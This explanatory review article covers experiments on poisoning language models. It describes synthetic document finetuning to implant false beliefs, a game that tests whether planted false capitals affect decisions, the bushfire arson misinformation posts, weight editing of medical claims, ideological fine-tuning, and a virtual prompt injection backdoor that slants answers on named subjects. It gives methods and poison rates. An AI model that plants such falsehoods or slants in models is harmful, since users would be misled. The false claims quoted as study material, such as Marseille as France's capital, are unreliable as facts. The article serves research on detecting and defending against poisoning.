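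The researchers then tried to repair the answers through activation patching. They copied a clean model's internal numbers at one layer into the poisoned model as it processed the same question, and checked whether it preferred the true answer again. This worked best in layers 19 to 24 of the smallest model and layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-parameter model. The repair was partial, with a success rate of 56.8% in the abstract and also a figure of 33.3% in the results section for patching a single layer. Patching three neighbouring layers didn't reliably work better than patching the best single layer.

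Patching the last layers is a weak way to locate the damage, because they hold something close to the finished answer, so copying them from a clean model comes close to copying its answer. The correlations that Churina and colleagues report also imply that the more strongly a model favoured the falsehood, the more patching moved it towards the truth, although they conclude that strongly favoured falsehoods are harder to repair. The correlation between the preference for the truth before patching and the gain from patching was −0.58 in the small model and −0.74 in the larger one.

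### Other wordings, other languages and other abilities

To test whether the model had only memorised a response to the training question, the researchers asked some questions in ten formats, including fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and a request for a single word. They report that the flips carried over to other formats, but their published example is mixed. At the first flip on the hockey question, five of the model's answers mentioned a ball, four mentioned a disc, which is the shape of a puck, and one mentioned neither. Three of the ten answers had been wrong before any poisoning.

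The damage also carried over to Russian, although the planted text was in English. A native speaker translated the questions, and the models gave fewer correct answers in both languages as training went on. In English they increasingly gave the planted answer, while in Russian more of their answers were ambiguous. The Russian result is therefore better evidence that the models lost the correct fact than that they learned the false one.

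In another test, the researchers gave poisoned models questions and the models' own wrong answers, then asked for explanations. Early in training, the models wrote fluent justifications, for example that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons. After more training, they often fell into loops or imitated forum posts. One model was asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France and responded with a request for tips for a long weekend there. The fluent explanations are weak evidence of a deep change, because a small model may rationalise any answer it is given, even if it has not been poisoned. The loops and forum posts are more informative, because they show that the training damaged the models so badly as assistants that a developer would be unlikely to release them.

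Scores fell sharply on HellaSwag, a general benchmark that tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Churina and colleagues blame the poison, but their matched 3-billion-parameter control, trained on truthful text, had lost 15 to 17 percentage points by the later stages. The poisoned models of that size lost 12 to 16 points on average. Although the control declined more gradually, its loss was about as large, so poison can't explain most of the drop at this size. The 7-billion-parameter models lost 21 to 27 points and had no control.

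The researchers also report that poisoning raised the largest model's score on a formal logic test from 47% to between 73% and 81%. The original 3-billion-parameter model had scored 86% on the same test, so the larger model's starting score looks suspiciously low. Some of its answers may have been correct but not in the expected form. Scores on a test of helpful and harmless answers barely changed, but they started at about 49%. That test uses pairs of answers, so random choices would score about 50%. The models were probably at chance level before the poisoning, which left little room for their scores to fall.

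### Implanting a belief with thousands of documents

Researchers have also tested whether a model can absorb a falsehood without degrading. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) did this for safety purposes in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, since a developer might, for example, want to replace a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject with errors. In synthetic document finetuning, one language model writes thousands of documents that take a claim for granted, and another model trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. The developer uses these documents deliberately, but they work in the same way as a poisoner's.

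The documents come from a pipeline with several steps:

1. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model extracts the key facts from it.
3. For each fact, the model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as textbooks or news reports, and develops ideas for each kind.
4. It writes several documents for each idea, then criticises and revises them.

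The revision step strengthened the implanted beliefs only modestly once a bug was fixed. Wang and colleagues had at first thought the effect was large, but they later found that the bug had kept the model that wrote the first drafts from seeing the description, which made those drafts inconsistent.

Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on 40,000 documents and repeated the test on several other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. They measured the result with four kinds of question. Two were multiple choice, one of which included the true and false versions among its options, and a third was open-ended. For the fourth and hardest, the models read full descriptions of both versions and chose which was more likely to be true. The models accepted a wide range of false claims, but on the hardest test they chose the false version less and less often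 as the claims became less plausible.

The choice of test can affect whether a false fact appears to have replaced the true one. The researchers trained Haiku on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the cube when given a physics problem, but picked the correct law when shown both side by side.

This helps reconcile the work with *Layer of Truth*, in which small models answered that Marseille is the capital of France. That error is as blatant as a false law of gravity, but Churina and colleagues mostly asked for the answer directly. They didn't give the models arguments for both Paris and Marseille and ask them to choose. In such a test, some of the models that answered Marseille might have chosen Paris.

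Wang and colleagues trained models on errors about hazardous topics, and the models almost always repeated those errors, even when users tried to get around the safety training. The models' general abilities and safety behaviour stayed the same, so a developer who ran only the usual benchmarks would have had little reason to suspect them.

### Testing how deep a belief goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used more demanding tests in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that had already been through post-training. Each training set combined 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, so half the documents were poisoned. Without the web pages and a special tag in front of each synthetic document, the model brought up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. An outside poisoner couldn't add such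 a tag to a developer's training setup, and the poisoning would be easier to detect if the model kept mentioning the same odd claim.

In their first group of tests, the researchers asked about each claim indirectly. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F, they requested code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentions the claim, but a model that has absorbed it should write different code and budget for more wear on the ovens. The trained models generally responded as if the claims were true, except for the most blatant falsehoods.

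The second group of tests challenged the implanted claims. In one, the model was told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, it had to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns. Most implanted claims survived all three tests, and the models sometimes defended them with supporting details from the invented world.

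Falsehoods were less durable when they were only stated in a model's instructions. Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 persuasive versions of the instructions for each claim and used the best one. The models acted on the claim in ordinary tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the same weakness even in models trained to accept facts from their instructions. These models gave in to push-back more easily than 25 models that had each been trained on 10,000 documents about one claim.

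Reasoning longer didn't help the model reject false claims either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before it answers, and made it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The amount of reasoning had almost no relationship to how often it gave the false answer. In one case the model recalled that 350°F is the common advice and still chose 450°F. Newer models reason at much greater length and may do better.

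Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the truth or the falsehood, and the researchers left unclear answers out of the score. If 30 answers out of 100 fit the falsehood, 10 fit the truth and 60 are unclear, the model scores 75%, although only 30% of its answers express the false belief.

### Looking for the falsehood inside the model

The third group of tests used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate true from false statements on general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. It usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false. But the results were similar when the model was only given the falsehood in its instructions, and it often abandoned those claims when challenged. A model can therefore pass this test without holding the belief firmly.

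In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model and included 20 more subjects about which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The implanted true claims also came from synthetic documents, so a probe that only detected such documents would get them wrong.

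The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods. It missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier but fairly obscure events. Its usefulness for finding poison is limited because the researchers already knew which claims were false and used them to train the probe. A detectable difference also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of this wording.

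### Which claims resist

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by how much the model already knew against them:

| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Easy to implant, and the strict probe missed it |
| Event before the training data ends | A golfer turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022 | Usually survived challenge, and the strict probe missed three of five |
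| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived challenge, but the strict probe could detect it |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge |

The claims in the first row don't overwrite anything, because the model never learned what really happened. Even the untrained model often favoured these falsehoods, since the researchers had picked surprising events and the false version was that they hadn't happened. The second and third rows are better evidence that new text can displace what a model has learned. A poisoner also has more reason to target claims like these, since changing what a chatbot says about a court case or a product might be far more useful than persuading it that gravity works differently.

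An implanted claim can also affect beliefs that the training documents never mention. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to investigate this. For example, a model that comes to believe a new planet has been discovered should become more confident that astronomy textbooks will need updating. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs changed too. An 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones.

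All of these results depend on what counts as a belief. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, which replicates part of the work by Wang and colleagues, argues that language models have belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs, and that the measures of belief are the main weakness of this research. For poisoning, the tendencies may be what matters, because a user who asks for an oven program gets the wrong temperature even if the model would have recognised the error in a debate.

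These experiments used far more false documents than most outsiders could plant. The 40,000 documents on one claim were 20 times the number of fake vaccine articles in the smallest medical test, and they made up half of a small training set rather than a tiny part of a huge one. Their variety also helped. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of a single description produced beliefs that generalised less well, so a poisoner who posted the same paragraph thousands of times would probably achieve less. Their models had also finished post-training before they were trained on the false documents, so no later training took place that might have weakened the effect.

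## Whether a planted falsehood reaches summaries and decisions

People ask chatbots for briefings, recommendations and plans more often than for single facts, but the model relies on facts to produce them. Slocum and colleagues looked at such uses with their oven programs and bakery budgets, but most poisoning experiments only ask the model directly about the planted claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether the model's answer to a direct question predicts whether the falsehood will appear in other tasks. They checked whether false capitals carried over into a guessing game and whether false Facebook posts carried over into news briefings.

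### A guessing game with a fixed rule

Tian and Rizoiu took eight existing models and trained them further on short statements about capital cities. The poisoned copy of each model was trained on false statements about certain countries, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. The matched control had true statements in the same positions. For the two smallest models, the poisoned training data contained 465 true statements and 1,000 false ones about each of 11 target countries. The false statements made up about 35% of tokens, far more than someone posting online could achieve in a real update. None of the training text mentioned the game.

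In the game, called Guess the Capital, a program tries to pick a country's capital using only the model's answers:

1. The program lays out eight city cards: the true capital, the planted false one and six other capitals.
2. It gives each card a code of seven zeros and ones. Any two codes differ in exactly four places.
3. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, one for each place in the code. Each question names the four cities that have a 1 in that place and asks whether the country's capital is among them.
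4. It writes down a 1 for each yes and a 0 for each no.
5. It picks the card whose code differs from the answers in the fewest places. If cards tie, it picks the one that best fits the probabilities behind the answers.

The program compares the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" for the four named cities, without having it write an answer. It then does the same for the other four cities and takes the difference between the two results, which cancels out any overall tendency to favour one of the two words.

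Suppose Paris has the code 1010101 and Berlin 0110011, so that four of the seven questions separate the two cities. If the model gets one of those four wrong, its answers are still closer to Paris, and the program picks the correct city. If three of the four answers point to Berlin, the program picks Berlin. If they split two and two, Paris, Berlin and one other city tie, so a model halfway between the truth and the falsehood can lead the program to pick a city that is neither the correct one nor the planted one.

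The program follows the same rule for both copies of a model, so if it picks different cards, the difference must come from the copies' answers.

### False answers, mostly correct choices

Tian and Rizoiu also tested each model directly. They gave it five sentence openings per country and checked whether the false capital had a higher probability per token than the true one. They trained each model five times, and these are the averages:

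| Model (parameters) | False capital preferred when asked directly | False card picked: control → poisoned | True card picked: control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
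| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, from Google (9 billion) | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear, from Moonshot (48 billion) | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons, but in the game, poisoning made the program pick the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. In the six models that Tian and Rizoiu tested with 4,000 false statements per country, the increase was 4.5 to 17.2 points.

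Part of this gap comes from the direct test, which checks only which capital the model rates as more likely, so a narrow win counts as much as a complete one. In separate runs with the same recipe, the false capital's average share of the two capitals' combined score was 61% in the smallest model and 57% in the next one up. False statements made up 68% of the statements about each country's capital, so a model that roughly matched this mixture would narrowly prefer the false capital every time. With 500 false statements against 465 true ones, the false capital won just 54.5% of the comparisons. It isn't very surprising that a model split about 60–40 between two capitals still gets many of the game's questions right. The program also tolerates a single wrong answer, which hides some of the damage. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favored the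 false one on 42.4% of boards, twice the rate at which the program ended up with the false card.

Still, the gap remains when the models write freely. In separate runs with 128 false statements per country, Tian and Rizoiu asked Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 for a sentence about each of 12 capitals, and each model stated the false capital for 11. In the game, poisoned Gemma led the program to the false card on 26 of 300 boards, compared with 8 for its control. Poisoned Llama did so on 3 boards and its control on 2. So Llama stated the falsehoods in plain sentences but hardly used them in the game, although this was a single training run.

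This seems to conflict with work by Slocum and colleagues, whose models used planted claims in practical tasks. The training text may explain the difference. Slocum's group wrote 40,000 varied documents for each claim, while the two smallest models in the capital experiment were trained repeatedly on the same five sentence patterns. Answering true or false about a list of cities is also an unusual task, and the smallest model did it badly even without poisoned training data.

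Another test by Tian and Rizoiu suggests that a planted falsehood is more likely to affect a model's other answers once the model has written it down. They asked three poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter models about the currency or continent of a country's capital. When asked for the answer alone, the models gave the one that matched the false capital on 1 of 231 questions. This rose to 63 when they were asked to name the capital first. One model, asked about Chile, answered "Chilean peso" when giving only the answer, but named Berlin and then the euro when asked for the capital first. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may therefore be more exposed. However, only four of the questions, all put to the same model, passed a stricter check that the model knew everything else it needed to answer.

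### Damage that the direct question misses

Poisoning lowered the share of correct picks by 3.3 to 26.4 points, more than the rise in false picks can account for. Gemma lost 26.4 points, but its false picks rose by only 10.3. Some of the other errors arose because a model answered some questions for the true capital and others for the false one, which can lead to a third city. In the smallest model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separated the two capitals but rose slightly on questions that didn't, as expected if the false fact caused the errors. Gemma's problem seems to have been broader, because in the runs with 128 false statements its accuracy also fell, from 89.3% to 70.2%, on questions with the same correct answer for both capitals.

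The false statements could still affect a model's picks when it answered the direct question correctly. At 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model's pick switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way on only about 3 and 1.5 boards, respectively.

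The log-likelihood margins explain this, because a fact can still pass when its margin has almost disappeared. Among the facts that passed in the smallest model, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one after truthful training, but only 1.16 times as probable after poisoning. This is a good reason to report the size of a preference, as Churina and colleagues did. However, Tian and Rizoiu found that even the size didn't reliably predict which countries would suffer most in the game.

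Unpoisoned models also use facts less reliably than they state them. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine writing task. The models corrected most of the claims presented alone, but went along with 19% to 90% of those same claims inside a task. GPT-5.1's correction rate fell from 96.3% to 10.0%. The tasks discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were partly following instructions. Users supplied the falsehoods in this experiment, whereas in the capital game the models had learned falsehoods and mostly didn't act on them. In both experiments, a model's answers to direct questions poorly predicted its behavior in a task.

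### The bushfire posts

Real misinformation usually combines figures with a story, and a model may learn one without the other. In January 2020, during Australia's severe bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021) explains that police had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people for bushfire-related offences. Only 24 people were charged over deliberately lit fires. Another 53 had allegedly ignored a total fire ban, and 47 had allegedly dropped a lit cigarette or match. The false version suited people who wanted to blame the fires on arson rather than climate change. Researchers writing in The Conversation traced that message to about 300 Twitter accounts.

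Tian and Rizoiu trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into other text so that they made up 1.76% of 256,000 tokens. One set of control models was trained on corrected versions of the posts and another on neutral text. Every model's training text also included the accurate statement that 183 people had faced legal action. The researchers trained three models of each kind and gave each one 12 prompts about the fires, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing. Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson.

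Fifteen of the poisoned models' 36 answers asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 from the models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answered questions that didn't mention arson. Briefings were the worst affected, with seven of nine making the claim. The three poisoned models made it in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers, while no control model made it in more than one of its 12.

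Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 13 or 18, so a tester who searched the answers for "183" would have missed the other eight. The models were bad with numbers in general. Even those trained on corrected posts gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as the poisoned models.

To find out which part of the posts taught the arson claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. They trained three models on each version and asked each model four questions:

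| What the passages stated | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Training on the arrest wording produced the arrest claim with either number, while training on the inflated number without that wording never did. The wording had a similar effect on the 12 earlier questions, where the arrest claim appeared in 14 and 16 of 36 answers after training on the arrest passages and in none after training on the others. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn the two parts separately. It is less clear that the model learned a "story", since it may only have picked up a repeated phrase. "24 people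 arrested for arson" is also a much smaller error than the claim in the original posts.

Tian and Rizoiu also argue that models retain the impression of a large number after they lose the exact figure. They asked the models trained on the Facebook posts how many people had faced charges over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. About a quarter of the way through training, 22 of 48 replies gave 183, and 78 of the 96 checks came out wrong. By the end, only 3 replies gave 183, but 86 checks came out wrong. Most of the replies that had given 183 now gave 133.

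That result only weakly supports a lasting impression, because the models trained on neutral text changed in the same way. Their wrong outcomes rose from 55 to 68 out of 96, often because they also answered 133, although they had not been trained on the posts. The false posts made things worse, since models trained on the corrected posts ended with 48 wrong outcomes. But none of the models answered 24 at the end, and the researchers determined the "decision" by applying a comparison to a number, rather than having the model make a choice.

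When the prompt explained the difference between the police categories, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 of the poisoned models' answers. A chatbot that retrieves an accurate page might therefore avoid the error, though the underlying association could remain.

### Correcting the facts afterwards

A developer who discovers poison could continue training without it, or train on the true facts. Training without the poison didn't help. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, after 2,048 further training steps on text that left out the target countries, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 of 165. Training on true statements restored the facts, but in one experiment it had a strange side effect.

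For that experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about the target capitals with a false one, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result, and then trained it on the true statements for the same number of steps. Control models that were first trained on true statements went through the same correction. Afterwards, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game they led the program to the true card on 10.8% of boards, less than the 12.5% expected from random picks, while the controls did so on 88.4%.

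Further training of any kind might cause some loss, so the researchers compared correction with the same amount of training on neutral text:

Extra loss = (poisoned model after correction − poisoned model after neutral text) − (control after correction − control after neutral text)

Each term is the percentage of correct picks in the game. The results for the three runs were −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points, so correction did far more harm to models that had previously been poisoned.

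Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the factual answer but not the decisions built on it. This is a little misleading, because the poisoned models had scored 81.1% to 93.5% in the game before the correction, and it was the correction that ruined their decisions, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The corrected models had more or less lost the ability to answer the game's questions, answering "true" about half the time whether or not it was correct. Even on questions where both capitals were on the same side, they were right only 39.1% of the time, against 86.1% for the corrected controls. They were no longer acting on the false facts, since only 25 of 825 picks were the planted capital.

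Corrected misinformation affects people quite differently. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes how readers of a news report often keep agreeing with a claim after the report has retracted it. The readers' judgments still lean towards the original claim, whereas the corrected models' errors were close to random.

The collapse may also be unusual, since the evidence for it comes from one small model, one kind of fact and three runs. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test three models on three kinds of fact, but six of the nine combinations failed a check of basic competence before any poisoning. In two of the remaining three, some truthfully trained controls also did badly after further training, so the researchers couldn't attribute the poor results to the poison.

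The poison had a milder effect when the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web. In that case, correction brought both the poisoned models and the controls to a 98.8% preference for the truth. The poisoned models' score in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and they did better than the controls in some runs and worse in others. The poison still had some effect after correction. The poisoned models preferred the true capitals by a much smaller margin than the controls did, and when told to use the false capital, they complied on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the controls.

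### Editing the weights instead of the data

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, reported that a single false medical claim spread into related text. They didn't plant any documents. They changed the weights of one layer, about 1.1% of the model, with a technique that treats the layer as a store of associations. The layer multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents a subject such as insulin, by a matrix of weights W. The result, v, carries what the model associates with that subject. The attacker first searches for a new v that makes the model complete a sentence with the false answer, then adjusts W so that

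W × k = new v

Han's group tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical claims and four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. After they edited a model to complete a sentence with the claim that aspirin treats cancer, it used words such as "gene", "cell" and "chemotherapy" more often. They also asked the edited models about other aspects of each subject, and the text became significantly more similar to the false claim, as measured by a separate language model. An earlier version of the work, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), reported that the text moved closer to the false claim in 79.8% of cases.

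Similarity is a loose measure of belief, because a sentence denying that aspirin treats cancer shares many words with one asserting it and could score almost as high. The edits may also work less well in ordinary use than in tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that editing methods with success rates of about 96% in the usual tests averaged 38.5% when models had to answer real questions in full. The usual tests often gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer and cut off its output at the right length. Han's group based their edits on a technique that held up better than most, but its success rate on Llama 3 still fell from 98.7% to 69.1%.

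The larger problem is that this method is model poisoning, which requires access to the weights, and Han and colleagues distinguish it from data poisoning. As a stand-in for data poisoning, they fine-tuned a model on the false statements, and those falsehoods carried over less well to related prompts. But training one layer on single sentences is a poor imitation of training a model on a corpus containing thousands of planted documents. Slocum and colleagues found the reverse when they used varied documents. The claims planted this way carried over into other tasks, while those implanted by weight editing mostly didn't.

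*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) provides more direct evidence, using 1,320 texts to show that a fact newly learned from text can turn up in unrelated contexts. The effect could be predicted from how probable the text's key word had been before training.

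## Experiments that give a model a political slant

Most experiments that try to give a model a political slant poison its post-training data. Some try to shift the model's whole political outlook, while others try to slant only its answers about one person or issue. A shift in outlook should also affect answers on subjects that the poison never mentioned, so researchers ask the model about those too.

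### A left and a right answer to every question

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, built a dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics in American politics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They started with survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and had GPT-4 write more until each topic had at least 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote a short left-leaning answer and a short right-leaning answer to each question, avoiding overt political labels.

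To measure a model's slant, the researchers put the questions to it and had GPT-4 label each answer as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. The bias score counts these labels as −1, 0 and 1 and takes the average:

S = (−1 × share left) + (0 × share neutral) + (1 × share right)

For example, when Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered questions about the economy, 83.0% of its answers were left-leaning, 0.1% neutral and 16.9% right-leaning. Its score was therefore −0.830 + 0.169 = −0.661. After training on right-leaning answers about gender, the shares were 10.9%, 19.5% and 69.7%, which gives −0.109 + 0.697 = 0.588. The score rose by about 1.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

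A model can score near zero even if almost all its answers lean left or right. Llama 2 started at −0.02 on immigration, which Chen and colleagues describe as a relatively neutral stance, but 50.0% of its answers leaned left and 48.1% leaned right.

The wording of the test probably contributed to this, because the prompt asked for an answer that reflected a distinct political ideology, although it allowed a neutral one. Ordinary users rarely ask for ideological answers, so they would probably see milder ones than those scored here. The comparison before and after training is still fair, because the prompt stayed the same.

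### Training on economics, testing on guns

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers at a time, all from one topic and one side. They first removed any training question that also touched on another topic, so that a shift elsewhere could not come from overlap. These are the scores on the other five topics after training on right-leaning answers about the economy. The last column gives the score of the right-leaning answers that GPT-4 had written for each topic:

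| Topic tested | Llama 2: before → after | GPT-3.5: before → after | GPT-4's right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 → +0.48 | −0.11 → +0.83 | +0.86 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 → +0.08 | −0.85 → +0.45 | +0.35 |
| Immigration | −0.02 → +0.20 | −0.29 → +0.78 | +0.87 |
| Race | −0.83 → +0.39 | −0.82 → +0.70 | +0.50 |
| Science | 0.00 → +0.27 | −0.52 → +0.34 | +0.34 |

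After training only on answers about the economy, GPT-3.5 scored further to the right on gender and race than the answers GPT-4 had written to be right-leaning, and it matched them on science. But GPT-4's right-leaning answers were often mild. GPT-4 itself labelled nearly half of those on gender and almost two-thirds of those on science as neutral.

The slant didn't always spread to other topics. When Llama 2 was trained on right-leaning answers about immigration, its score on guns moved slightly to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25. A left-leaning slant spread more reliably in that model. Training on left-leaning answers about the economy moved its immigration score from −0.02 to −0.80, whereas training on right-leaning ones raised it only to 0.20. Scores on the training topic are less informative, because Chen and colleagues appear to have tested the models on the same questions they had trained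 them on.

### A hundred answers, or one in fifty

Chen and colleagues then trained Llama 2 on fewer answers, all about gender. One hundred left-leaning answers brought its scores on race and the economy close to −1, and raising the number to 500 changed them little. One hundred right-leaning answers moved the model well to the right on those two topics, but hardly at all on immigration.

The 100 poisoned answers were the entire training set, a poison rate of 100%. A real developer would mix them with many thousands of other examples, so this result does not show that 100 poisoned examples are enough to slant a chatbot in practice.

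In a further test closer to that situation, the researchers mixed 1,000 slanted answers about gender into Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general requests and answers. The slanted answers made up about 2% of the examples, but the model's scores on other topics still shifted substantially. Training on Alpaca alone had moved the model somewhat to the left, so the proper baseline is the Alpaca-trained model rather than the original one.

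The 2% rate probably understates the poison's influence. Most of Alpaca has nothing to do with politics, so the slanted answers must have been a far larger share of the political examples. That rate also still meant 1,000 slanted answers, and Chen and colleagues didn't test 100 among 50,000 ordinary ones.

### GPT-4 as both writer and judge

GPT-4 both wrote the slanted answers and judged the results, so the evaluation could be circular. A model could learn GPT-4's stock phrases for right-leaning answers, such as appeals to individual responsibility, and use them on any topic. GPT-4 might then label those answers right-leaning even if the model's positions had hardly changed.

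Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three human annotators. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 to 0.73 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1), but agreement was poor on neutral answers. The check also used answers written by GPT-4 rather than by the fine-tuned models.

A better check used the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements written by people. Its own scoring algorithm placed models further towards the libertarian left after left-leaning training and further towards the authoritarian right after right-leaning training. The researchers also had Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, label the answers, and calculated the change in bias score:

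| Model | After left-leaning training | After right-leaning training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.52 to −0.71 | +0.03 to +0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.35 to −0.65 | +0.63 to +0.89 |

The ranges cover the six training topics. The GPT-3.5 results held up well, but Llama 2's rightward shift was much smaller than on the original questions, and it almost disappeared after right-leaning training on race. Some of Llama 2's apparent shift may therefore depend on the original questions or on the judge.

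*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often changed models' scores on the test significantly, whatever the content of the training data, so a changed score alone is poor evidence of a planted ideology. This is less of a problem for Chen and colleagues, because their left-leaning and right-leaning data moved the same model in opposite directions, which a general side effect of fine-tuning wouldn't do.

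### A slant on one person or issue

A poisoner might want a chatbot to disparage one politician and otherwise behave normally. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attack with three subjects as triggers: Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion.

The researchers had ChatGPT write questions about each subject and an older OpenAI model answer them, with an instruction to slant the tone. They left this instruction out of the training data, so each example contained only a question and a slanted answer. They replaced 520 ordinary examples in the Alpaca data with these, a poison rate of 1%, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the result.

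Their matched control trained on the same 520 questions, but with answers written without the instruction. This separates the effect of the slant from the effect of seeing more material about Biden. ChatGPT then labelled the tone of each model's answers to 200 new questions per subject:

| Subject and planted tone | Ordinary Alpaca model | Control with unslanted answers | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
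| Biden, negative | 0.0% | 0.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 4.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Biden, positive | 82.5% | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 34.5% | 73.0% |

Each percentage is the share of answers with the planted tone. The control stayed close to the ordinary model in every row, which is good evidence that the slanted answers caused the change. Positive poison made less difference for Biden and OpenAI because the model was already positive about them.

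Abortion was the hardest subject to slant negatively and OpenAI the easiest. Yan and colleagues suspect that the model had less to unlearn about OpenAI, which was fairly new, than about abortion, which people had written about for decades. But the poisoned models may simply have copied poison that was milder on abortion. When the model that wrote the poison answered the test questions under the negative instruction, only 34.0% of its answers about abortion were negative, compared with 44.0% for Biden and 76.5% for OpenAI. The poisoned models came close to all three figures.

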